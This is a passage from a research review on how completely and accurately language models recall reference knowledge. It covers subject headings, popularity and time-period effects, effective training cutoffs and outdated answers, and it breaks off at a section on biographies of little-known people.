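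Sun and colleagues removed the bottom level of Amazon's product taxonomy, which holds 25,777 categories, or 59% of the total. They then gave Llama-2-70B the name of a removed category and a list of products, and asked it to pick out the ones that belonged. It found 79% of the right products, and 71% of its picks were correct. They concluded that models could take over the lower levels of common taxonomies, but the experiment shows that a model can sort products into a category it is given, which is much easier than recalling the removed categories from memory.

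### Definitions and synonyms in WordNet

WordNet, a large database of English words, would be a natural source for a test of definitions. It groups words into sets of synonyms, gives each set a short definition, and links it to broader and narrower sets. Version 3.0 has 117,659 sets, according to *LMMS Reloaded* (2021). "Mouse" belongs to several, including one for the rodent and one for the computer device.

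WordNet tests of language models mostly measure recognition. *Does He Wink or Does He Nod?* (2021) tests whether models can match nouns and verbs to definitions, using groups of at least five synonym sets that share a broader term. The other definitions in a group are demanding distractors, but the right one is always among the options. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (2024) uses WordNet to test whether models recognise that one verb entails another.

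There seems to be no published figure for how many of WordNet's entries a model can reproduce. Measuring this would require deciding what counts as reproduction. A model that knows English well can write a good definition of "mouse" without remembering WordNet's, so lenient marking would mainly test its English. An exact match would be better evidence that the model had memorised the entry, but requiring one would fail many usable definitions. Synonym sets would be easier to mark, because a word either belongs to the set or doesn't.

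### Subject headings that do not exist

Library catalogues provide better evidence on whether models can produce a vocabulary's exact terms. The Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH) is a list of roughly half a million headings that libraries use to describe what books are about. Each concept has one authorised heading, often with variants that point to it, and cataloguers can add subdivisions, as in "Chimpanzees – Bibliography". Researchers typically give a model a book's title, sometimes with a summary, and ask for headings. Choosing a topic takes judgement, but a model that gives a heading outside the vocabulary has failed to recall its terms, even if the heading fits the book well.

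In *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, Dobreski and Hastings (2025) gave 50 textbook exercises to three free chatbots in May 2024. ChatGPT gave an acceptable heading for 54% of the exercises, Gemini for 26% and Copilot for 10%. Dobreski and Hastings also checked every heading the chatbots proposed, whether or not it suited the book. In a similar test a year later, described in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, Holstrom requested headings for 40 works.

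| Chatbot | Year of test | Headings proposed | Invalid or unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2024 | 298 | 37% |
| Copilot | 2024 | 125 | 48% |
| Gemini | 2024 | 133 | 52% |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 340 | 26% |
| Copilot | 2025 | 360 | 41% |

These figures do not show that the chatbots improved between the two tests, because the tests counted errors differently. Dobreski and Hastings counted a heading as invalid if its parts were real but wrongly combined. Holstrom counted misused subdivisions separately, and found them in 16% of ChatGPT's headings and 29% of Copilot's. Between 26% and 42% of ChatGPT's headings in 2025 had at least one of the two faults, depending on how often both occurred in the same heading. That range includes the 2024 figure.

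An earlier study is roughly consistent with these results, though its success rate is lower because it scored whole sets of headings. Chow, Kao and Li (2024), in *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment*, gave GPT-3.5 the titles and summaries of 30 theses. The model assigned three to five headings to each thesis, and all the headings were valid for only seven theses. If each thesis had four headings and errors were independent, this result would imply that about 69% of the individual headings were valid.

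Some of GPT-3.5's headings, such as "Ethnohydrology" and "Growth mindset", were not in the vocabulary at all. Others were variants of an authorised heading. For example, it gave "Zooarchaeology" where LCSH uses "Animal remains (Archaeology)", and "Personal growth" where LCSH uses "Maturation (Psychology)". It also made up headings that followed the pattern of real ones. LCSH has "Group counseling for teenagers" and "Group counseling for girls", and GPT-3.5 added "Group counseling for men", which would be hard to identify as invented without checking the list.

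Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, give a rough measure of how many headings models miss because they get the wording wrong. They asked five models for the headings of 2,100 books, ignoring subdivisions. Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the headings that cataloguers had assigned. When a program replaced each term missing from LCSH with the closest real one, this rose to 52%. In many of these cases, the model had apparently identified the right concept but not the official term. DeepSeek-R1 did best without this correction, at 69%, but it proposed 13 headings per book, and only 14% of them matched the cataloguers' choices.

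That 14% is a poor measure of memory, since a heading can be real and suitable without being the one a cataloguer picked. *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) compared 465,187 works that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had all catalogued. The three libraries assigned identical headings to only 39% of the works, though they shared at least one main heading for 93% when subdivisions were ignored. Checking whether each heading exists avoids depending on the cataloguer's choice.

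A model may produce a valid heading by remembering a particular book's catalogue record rather than the vocabulary, since, as Tang points out, models train on public catalogues that already contain the correct headings for published books. Holstrom's test included ten invented books, which have no such records. ChatGPT's share of unauthorised headings was about the same for these (26%) as for well-known books (25%), which suggests that it wasn't relying much on remembered records. Copilot's share rose from 29% for well-known books to 49% for invented ones. Copilot could search the web and sometimes cited pages, so it had probably copied some headings for the real books, and its overall score does not measure parametric memory alone.

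Producing valid LCSH headings requires more than knowing every term on the list. In Tang's benchmark, 79% of headings have at least one subdivision, and the rules for adding subdivisions fill a separate manual of more than 300 instruction sheets. In *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, Chan connected Claude to the Library of Congress's live list of headings and found that this alone did not ensure properly constructed headings. When Chan asked Claude to justify some of its choices, it replied that it had relied on its training instead of the official rules.

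### Vocabularies with little or no direct evidence

No comparable counts seem to exist for Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the thesaurus that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research. MeSH had almost 30,000 main terms in 2021, so a complete test would be feasible. *A longitudinal study of subject headings created by generative AI models* (2026) describes a continuing test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on MeSH and three other vocabularies, and says that such models often fall short on subject headings.

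Researchers have done more work on the GND, the authority file of German-speaking libraries, but much of it does not rely on recall. In *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), language models write keywords freely and a program then matches them to GND terms, so the final output contains only real terms even if the models remember few of them. The matching can also cause errors, as when the program matched country names to unrelated subjects because the supplied list lacked them.

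The choice of terms matters here as well. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026) uses 204,056 GND entries that cataloguers had assigned at least once to recent German scientific literature. The full GND has over 1.3 million entries, so the benchmark leaves out at least 84% of them.

No direct test seems to exist for the Getty vocabularies or for AGROVOC, the agricultural thesaurus of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The counts of invalid LCSH headings include no chatbots newer than 2025. It is still unknown how much of any thesaurus a current model could write out with the preferred terms, synonyms and links all correct.

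## How recall depends on popularity

GPT-4 was far more likely to recall an ontology code if many web pages contained it. Researchers have found a similar pattern for ordinary facts, such as who wrote a book or where a scientist studied. They usually take triples from a knowledge base, turn them into questions, estimate how popular each fact or its subject is, and compare a model's scores at different levels of popularity. Estimating popularity is the hard part, because the ideal measure is how often a fact appears in the model's training data, which most developers do not publish. Most studies therefore use a substitute such as page views.

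### Counting documents in the training data

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied two families of models with public training data, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). For questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of general-knowledge questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they ran an entity linker, which matches names in text to entries in a knowledge base, over 2.1 terabytes of text.

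BLOOM-176B answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. That is roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend held, five times as much text of the same kind would add only about 7 points. Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that more varied text would help much, because the same facts tended to be common in all the collections they compared. Rank correlations between the collections' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

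The counts are too high, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The study also covers few very rare facts. Most TriviaQA questions had between 100 and 100,000 matching documents, and the researchers dropped any question with none because they assumed the linker had made a mistake.

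### Tests built to include obscure subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions meant to cover the tail better. The questions are based on Wikidata triples of 16 relation types, and PopQA measures popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and correctness was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

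The pattern also depended on the relation. Scores rose steadily with popularity for questions about a film's director, but were high and showed no trend for questions about which country something is in, probably because names often indicate the country. When few answers were possible, models also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Such guesses can be right for obscure subjects too, which makes popularity look less important than it is.

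In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions from DBpedia, the film database IMDb, the book site Goodreads and two databases of academic papers. They ranked the entities of each type by popularity and split each list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In a dictionary of 1,000 people whose popularity follows Zipf's law, the head would be 6 people, the torso 76 and the tail 918. Real lists can be even more lopsided. IMDb has 767 titles in the head, 4,113 in the torso and 7.5 million in the tail when popularity is measured by the number of user votes.

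The prompt told models to answer "unsure" if they were not confident. The table gives results for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The last column gives their accuracy on the questions they attempted.

| Model | Group | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 35% |
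| Llama 2 70B | Torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 14% |

GPT-4's coverage halved between the head and the tail, but its accuracy fell much less because it more often answered that it was unsure. Llama 2 gave this answer at a similar rate in all three groups, so wrong answers replaced most of the correct answers it lost.

GPT-4's overall score of 31% gives equal weight to the head, torso and tail, but nearly all the entries in a reference resource are in the tail. On the IMDb questions, GPT-4 got 59% right in the head, 55% in the torso and 11% in the tail. These average 42%, but weighting the groups by their actual sizes gives about 11%. For DBpedia, where the tail is less extreme, the same adjustment lowers the score from 37% to 29%.

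### Page views, links and document counts

Models can miss facts even about popular subjects. When Sun and colleagues kept only the most popular tenth of the head, GPT-4 still answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, it named Balliol instead of Churchill College, Cambridge. Few of the many texts that mention Trinity include this link.

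Page views and votes measure how interested readers are in a subject. Other measures, such as the number of Wikipedia links to a page or the number of facts a database holds about an entity, better reflect how much people have written about it. But all of these give one number per entity, so Trinity's sister college and its location get the same popularity score. The document counts are more precise because they depend on the subject and the answer together.

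Kandpal and colleagues tested how much it matters that the question's entity and the answer's entity appear together by also counting documents that mention only one of them. Both counts correlated with scores across the whole question set, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Similarly, in the ontology tests, recall of a code depended more on mentions of the code than on mentions of the term.

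Page views are still the practical choice for most purposes. Counting pairs requires access to the training data and a lot of computation, and it leaves out any question where the linker finds no entity in the answer. That probably excludes most questions about dates, which make up much of a biographical dictionary. Page views can show that a model knows less about obscure people than about famous ones, but they don't reliably predict whether it knows a particular fact.

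The popularity measure also changes what counts as the tail. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by votes for IMDb titles, which put 99.94% of them in the tail, and by number of facts for DBpedia entities, which put 83% of them in the tail. A tail score from one study may therefore describe much better-known entities than a tail score from another.

### Is rarity the cause?

Questions about obscure subjects might be harder for reasons besides a lack of training text. Obscure subjects often share a name with something better known. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, the expected answer was Stuart Woods, but it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a famous novel with the same title. The answer key is also more likely to be wrong for obscure subjects, because fewer people check their database entries. Even carefully made tests have wrong keys, and Haas and colleagues had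 to correct some when they revised SimpleQA to make SimpleQA Verified.

These problems are unlikely to explain most of the decline. If GPT-4 knew tail facts as well as head facts, confusing names and wrong answer keys would have to spoil more than half of the tail questions, while leaving the head questions intact, to lower its score from 40% to 19%. On the IMDb questions, they would have to spoil more than 80%. The tail didn't have harder types of question either, because Sun and colleagues used each question template equally often in all three groups.

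Kandpal and colleagues also found that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when given the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer.

The best evidence that training text matters comes from an experiment in the same study. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every matching document (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. It had also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse in general.

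On questions that originally had few matching documents, both models did poorly and the difference was small. This suggests that the first model had learned little from those documents and that many of its right answers were guesses. The experiment doesn't show how much a model gains when a fact goes from, say, 5 documents to 50, because it removed all the documents for each question. Later training experiments control the number of repetitions directly.

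Rarity may also affect whether a model can recall a fact more than whether it has stored it. Calderon and colleagues found that the best recent models have stored most rare facts but often fail to produce them when asked.

### Do larger models know more of the tail?

Both early studies cast doubt on larger models as a fix for poor recall of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's score on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 matching documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. By extending that line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has, to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

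Mallen and colleagues found even less benefit from model size. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. The models' overall scores of 25% and 35% imply that they got about 29% and 41% right on the other 10,000 questions. GPT-3 therefore led by about 12 points on the better-known subjects and only 3 on the obscure ones. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can recall facts about somewhat less popular subjects, but that no model of practical size would recall most of the tail. They thought other studies had found larger benefits because those studies used questions about popular subjects.

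Neither result is a good forecast for current models. The BLOOM estimate assumes that only model size changes, but training data has also grown. The largest models of that time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and open collections of training text now contain trillions. Developers have also improved how they select text and train models.

Size doesn't reliably predict recall among recent models either. A 2026 test used questions to which sources give two different answers. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave both answers to 19% of them. Its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba promoted for its coding ability, has the same number of parameters but gave both answers to only 10%.

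### Facts with two accounts

That test is ElephantBench, which Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Most question sets accept one answer, but sources often disagree about details such as birth dates, and a good reference work would record the disagreement. Pan and colleagues looked for such disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data. One language model compared pairs of pages and flagged contradictions, another turned these into questions, and a third searched the web for independent support for each answer. Human reviewers then rejected faulty items, leaving 1,094 questions based on 402 separate disagreements.

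One question concerns Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. Models were told to report every value they remembered if reputable sources disagreed, and to say so if they did not know. A model failed a question if it gave neither value or clearly endorsed a wrong one, so abstentions counted as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 90% to 93% of a sample. The table shows results for seven of the 32 models.

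| Model | Both accounts | One account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The low failure rates are weak evidence that these models recall long-tail knowledge well, because either of two answers was enough to avoid failure and many of the subjects are famous. Besides Mother Teresa, they include Marilyn Monroe, Frederick Douglass and the Spanish flu. In many questions, only the second account is obscure. For example, 25 of the 32 models gave either 1975 or 1978 as the year Mary Leakey discovered the Laetoli footprints, but none gave both.

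Omitting the second account can be reasonable. August 27 was the day of Mother Teresa's baptism, and the models that mentioned both dates typically explained this. Other second accounts are probably mistakes, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a well-supported account can still be wrong. But a user who gets one date without comment can't tell whether the model rejected the other or failed to recall it.

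Models did best when sources differed in how they measured or estimated something. On these questions, the 32 models gave both accounts 39% of the time on average, compared with only 18% when sources simply contradicted each other or differed in timing. They also did much better on people, organisations and events (39%) than on consumer products (6%). Letting models write intermediate text before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 14 points but made almost no difference for the smallest Qwen models.

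Different models missed different accounts. At least one of the 32 models gave both accounts on 81% of the questions, and none did on the other 206.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their web collection supported each account, leaving out those they had used to write the questions. They estimated how each count related to the results while holding the other constant. The changes below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the count.

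| More documents for | Both accounts | One account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4 points | +14 points | −10 points |
| The less common account | +15 points | −15 points | 0 points |

More text about the common account makes a model more likely to know something about the subject, and more text about the rarer account makes it more likely to give both. The two accounts concern the same detail of the same subject, so an ambiguous name or an unusual topic affects both. This makes the result harder to explain away than a comparison of famous and obscure subjects. However, well-known disagreements may have many documents on each side and also some that state both accounts in one sentence, which would be much easier to learn from. The counts also come from a public collection, which may differ from the models' training data.

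### Short answers without search in late 2026

Scores on short factual questions have risen quickly. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the rise may come from how the questions were chosen. OpenAI selected the original SimpleQA questions to be difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering partly favoured questions that were hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with different gaps in its knowledge would score higher on these questions even if it knew no more overall.

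These scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own version of the test by Haas and colleagues, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asking for their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare what models can produce more fairly, but they no longer show how often a model would decline without being asked to guess.

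AA-Omniscience measures both. The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. For this version, Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions and all 600 questions it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower without the easy questions. Because of these changes, Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the scores are not comparable with those from 2025.

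At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led on coverage on this version. It got 68% of the questions right and had an index of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and abstained or been partly right on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on the index, had a hallucination rate of only 11%. Together with its index of 54, this implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and abstained or was partly right on the remaining 37%. Excluding partly right answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were correct, compared with 76% of Fable's. Fable would fill in more of a reference resource, but would introduce four to five times as many errors.

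A model can also get better at abstaining without answering fewer questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that GPT-6 Astra answered at least as large a share of questions correctly.

Current models clearly recall more facts than GPT-4 did when Sun and colleagues tested it. But neither test sorts its questions by the popularity of the fact, so the new scores don't measure how much of the gain is in long-tail facts. Rerunning the Head-to-Tail questions on a 2026 model would be a more direct way to find out.

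## How recall depends on the period a fact comes from

The period a fact comes from can affect recall in three ways. Most older periods have less text about them, so a model has fewer chances to learn their facts. Text about the last months before a model's training data ends is also scarce, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. When a fact changes, as when a country gets a new president, older texts still contain the previous answer and may outnumber the newer ones.

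### The dates in GPT-4.1's output

GPTKB, the collection of statements from GPT-4.1, gives a rough picture of which periods a model's output covers. Ghosh and colleagues found 2.7 million triples whose relation name contains "year" or "date" and whose object a program could read as a date. More than 75% of these dates are later than 1917. The number per year peaks at 2020 and falls sharply around June 2024, the model's stated cutoff. The collection has 232 death dates in 2024, with fewer than 20 a month from June onwards.

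The eighteenth century has two spikes, with 2,934 dates in 1753 and 4,233 in 1758. More than 80% of these give the year someone described a plant or animal species. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published *Species Plantarum* in 1753 and the tenth edition of *Systema Naturae* in 1758, and biologists treat them as the starting points of scientific naming. Thousands of species therefore share one of these two years, and a model that knows Linnaeus named an animal can often answer 1758 correctly without remembering anything about that animal's entry.

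These numbers count right and wrong dates alike, so they don't measure error rates. Ghosh and colleagues call the concentration after 1917 a recency bias, but human-edited reference works may also contain mostly recent dates. If 85% of Wikidata's dates were later than 1917, for example, GPT-4.1's output could lean towards the past by comparison. Ghosh and colleagues compare GPTKB with Wikidata on topics and on the ratio of women to men but not on dates, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 favours recent periods more than Wikidata does.

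### Accuracy from the Neolithic to the industrial age

The broadest test of accuracy by period uses Seshat, a databank in which historians and research assistants record features of past societies. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned 36,000 of its data points into questions about more than 600 societies, most from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each question names a society and a period and asks whether a feature, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. "Inferred" means historians have only indirect evidence. The prompts included four solved examples, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

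"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could score 47% by always giving it. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of separate scores for each of the four answers. A model that always gives the same answer gets 25% on this measure. Of the seven models they tested in August 2024, GPT-4-Turbo did best, with 46.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst, with 33.6%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists the ordinary percentage of correct answers, which was 53% for both GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, only six points better than always answering "present".

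The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the periods.

| Period | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55% | 41% | 48% | 47% |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 54% | 49% | 47% | 43% |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 53% | 48% | 42% | 40% |
| 500 BCE–0 | 45% | 46% | 41% | 39% |
| 500–1000 CE | 44% | 45% | 40% | 38% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 39% | 40% | 37% | 36% |

All four models did worst on the most recent of these periods, although the amount of text about each period would suggest the opposite. One reason may be that Seshat has questions only where historians could record an answer, so a poorly documented era has fewer questions but not necessarily harder ones. General knowledge also answers more of the questions about early eras. For example, a model can infer from the rough date of writing's invention that no society had it in 7000 BCE, without recalling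 anything else about the society. By 1500 CE, many answers differ from one society to the next. Hauser and colleagues similarly suggest that the complexity of more recent history makes it harder for models.

Random guessing may also score higher in the earliest eras. For 10,000 to 8000 BCE, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored exactly 33.3%, which a model would get by always giving the same answer if only three of the four possible answers were ever correct in that period. So the test is weak evidence that models recall individual facts about ancient societies better than facts about modern ones.

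Differences between regions were smaller. GPT-4-Turbo scored 49% on Latin America, 44% on Europe, 43% on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38% on Oceania. Other tests have found a stronger Western advantage. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history benchmarks and reports that scores fall sharply as tests move from Western to global topics and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which models did worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including French history.

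Nobody seems to have repeated the Seshat test with newer models. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a review from June 2026, reports that researchers had not yet systematically compared models that think before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with other models on historical tasks. Some newer history tests measure skills other than recall. For example, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, wrote 400 questions about China's imperial examinations to test reasoning from evidence.

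### Events of the last decade

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2025) tests recall of recent events with 17,370 English questions written from sources that Wikipedia cites in its yearly summaries for the world and for 22 countries. The accuracy of the nine models tested was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 to April 2025, partly because many of the later events happened after the models' training data ended. GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points overall but by only 2 points on events before 2023, so its advantage came mostly from knowing about more recent events.

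For the years that all the models' training data covered, recall depended more on where an event happened than on when. On events before 2023, models scored at least 20 points lower for nine of the countries than for the United States, with a largest gap of 40 points.

Two other tests suggest that recent facts, or facts tied to particular years, are harder to recall, but neither isolates the effect of period. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models did best on historical and timeless questions from French trivia and worst on questions about the 2000s to the 2020s, though several larger models still did well on these. The recent questions included more popular culture and news, which were among the hardest categories. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, every model did better on timeless questions than on those limited to certain years. But limiting the years adds a condition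 that the model has to apply, which would make a question harder whatever the period.

### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model may know much less about the months before it than about earlier years. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a particular resource matches, and found that this often differs greatly from the stated date. One cause is that new web crawls collect a lot of old text. Another is that duplicate filters miss near-identical copies, so several old versions of an article can end up in the training data alongside the latest one. A model with a 2023 cutoff might therefore give the tax rules of 2022. It could also give outdated entries from a thesaurus or code list that has many editions online.

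Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for models' effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, around seven for each week. They told the models to say "I don't know" if unsure. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method found the dates at which the average score changed abruptly. The table shows results for five of the 35 models.

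| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates of drops | Average score before first drop | Declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Mar 2024, June 2024 | 1.25 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

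Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.93 between its two drops, about a quarter less than before February 2023. It therefore recalled a fair amount about the last two years of its training data, but less than about earlier years. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined almost every question about events after June 2024, seven months before its stated cutoff. It may have been able to answer some of them, since developers can train models to decline questions about recent events.

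Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop may mark the end of a first phase of training, which the developer followed with a smaller amount of newer text. However, 11 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. A shared cause is more plausible, such as a change in the web text they all used or harder questions from that date on.

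A model's knowledge may also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Even so, models are often used long after their cutoffs. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of late 2024 for GPT-5.5 and early 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ICD-10-CM gets new codes every October, so a model whose knowledge ends in early 2025 would lack those from October 2025 and October 2026.

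### Period with popularity held fixed

Recent events might be hard to recall only because most of them are obscure. Li and Shi (2026) tested this in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* with 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. They asked 36 models about each event and gave credit for any specific, true fact not in the question. On average, 61% of models earned credit for events in the bottom tenth by first-year Wikipedia page views, compared with 95% for the top tenth. The share rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in views.

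Among events with equal page views, those from 2022 scored 3 points lower than those from 2021, which could be chance, but those from 2023 scored 13 points lower than those from 2021. That 13-point drop is slightly larger than the drop from having a tenth as many page views. Three of the models had cutoffs in the last three months of 2023, too few to account for most of the gap.

This effect may still be due to how often the training data mentions an event, which page views measure only roughly. Li and Shi think text about the 2023 events was still accumulating, and predict the gap will shrink in later models.

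They found no such effect for earlier years. Among gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the year of the medal was almost unrelated to how many models recognised the person. Models also recognised Nobel laureates from decades ago, though laureates are so famous that almost every model knows them. There seems to be no comparable test for earlier centuries. A test could match eighteenth-century and twentieth-century people on page views and ask models the same questions about both groups.

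Dates from any period are often harder to recall than names because, like ontology codes, they appear in few of the texts about a subject. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), models did particularly badly on the founding years of towns, which usually appear only in the history section of a town's Wikipedia page.

### Outdated answers

Facts that change can produce wrong answers even about well-known subjects. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates answers that were correct at a model's cutoff from answers that were already out of date by then. For the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf. He was still governor at the cutoff, so the model could not have recalled the correct answer, Josh Shapiro. But for the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it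 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff.

In the second kind of error, the model gives the older fact even though it may have learned the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues studied this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), using 8,746 changes of office-holder in Wikidata, such as new heads of government, chief executives and coaches. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names. When the question had no date, the models gave the old name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected if they had learned neither name.

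The researchers then kept only the cases where a model gave the new name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model preferred the old name without the date and the new one with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest rate, that is about 7% of all the changes tested. Adding a date to a question would therefore correct only a small part of these models' outdated answers. Models switched names at the highest rate on questions about heads of state.

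Words like "most recent" don't reliably produce the latest answer either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used prompts such as "What city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics?" and inferred a year from each answer. These years varied widely and were usually well before the cutoff.

Models can also have difficulty recalling an older version of a fact when a question asks for it. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on medical guidelines, then changed the year in each question so that an earlier version of the guideline applied. Accuracy on the earlier versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. This matters because users of reference resources often need the entry that was valid at a particular time, such as the billing code for an operation five years ago.

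A model's confidence is little help in finding outdated answers. When Elbadry and colleagues compared facts that had changed since the cutoff with facts that had not, methods based on confidence or likely correctness picked out the changed fact in 49% to 56% of random pairs, close to chance. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations did so in 80% to 93%. The classifier can't detect the change itself, which happened after the cutoff, so it presumably relies on signs that a fact was likely to change. In a simulation where a user could check only 20% of answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts. A simpler rule based on how often facts change found 49% and doesn't need access to the model's activations.

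## Audits of biographies of little-known people

A biography of a minor figure is hard for a model to write because much of it consists of dates, places and jobs held that are hard to guess, the person may share a name with someone better known, and most of the facts may come from a single web page. The model's biography mixes right and wrong facts, often in the same sentence, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative.

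### Checking a biography claim by claim

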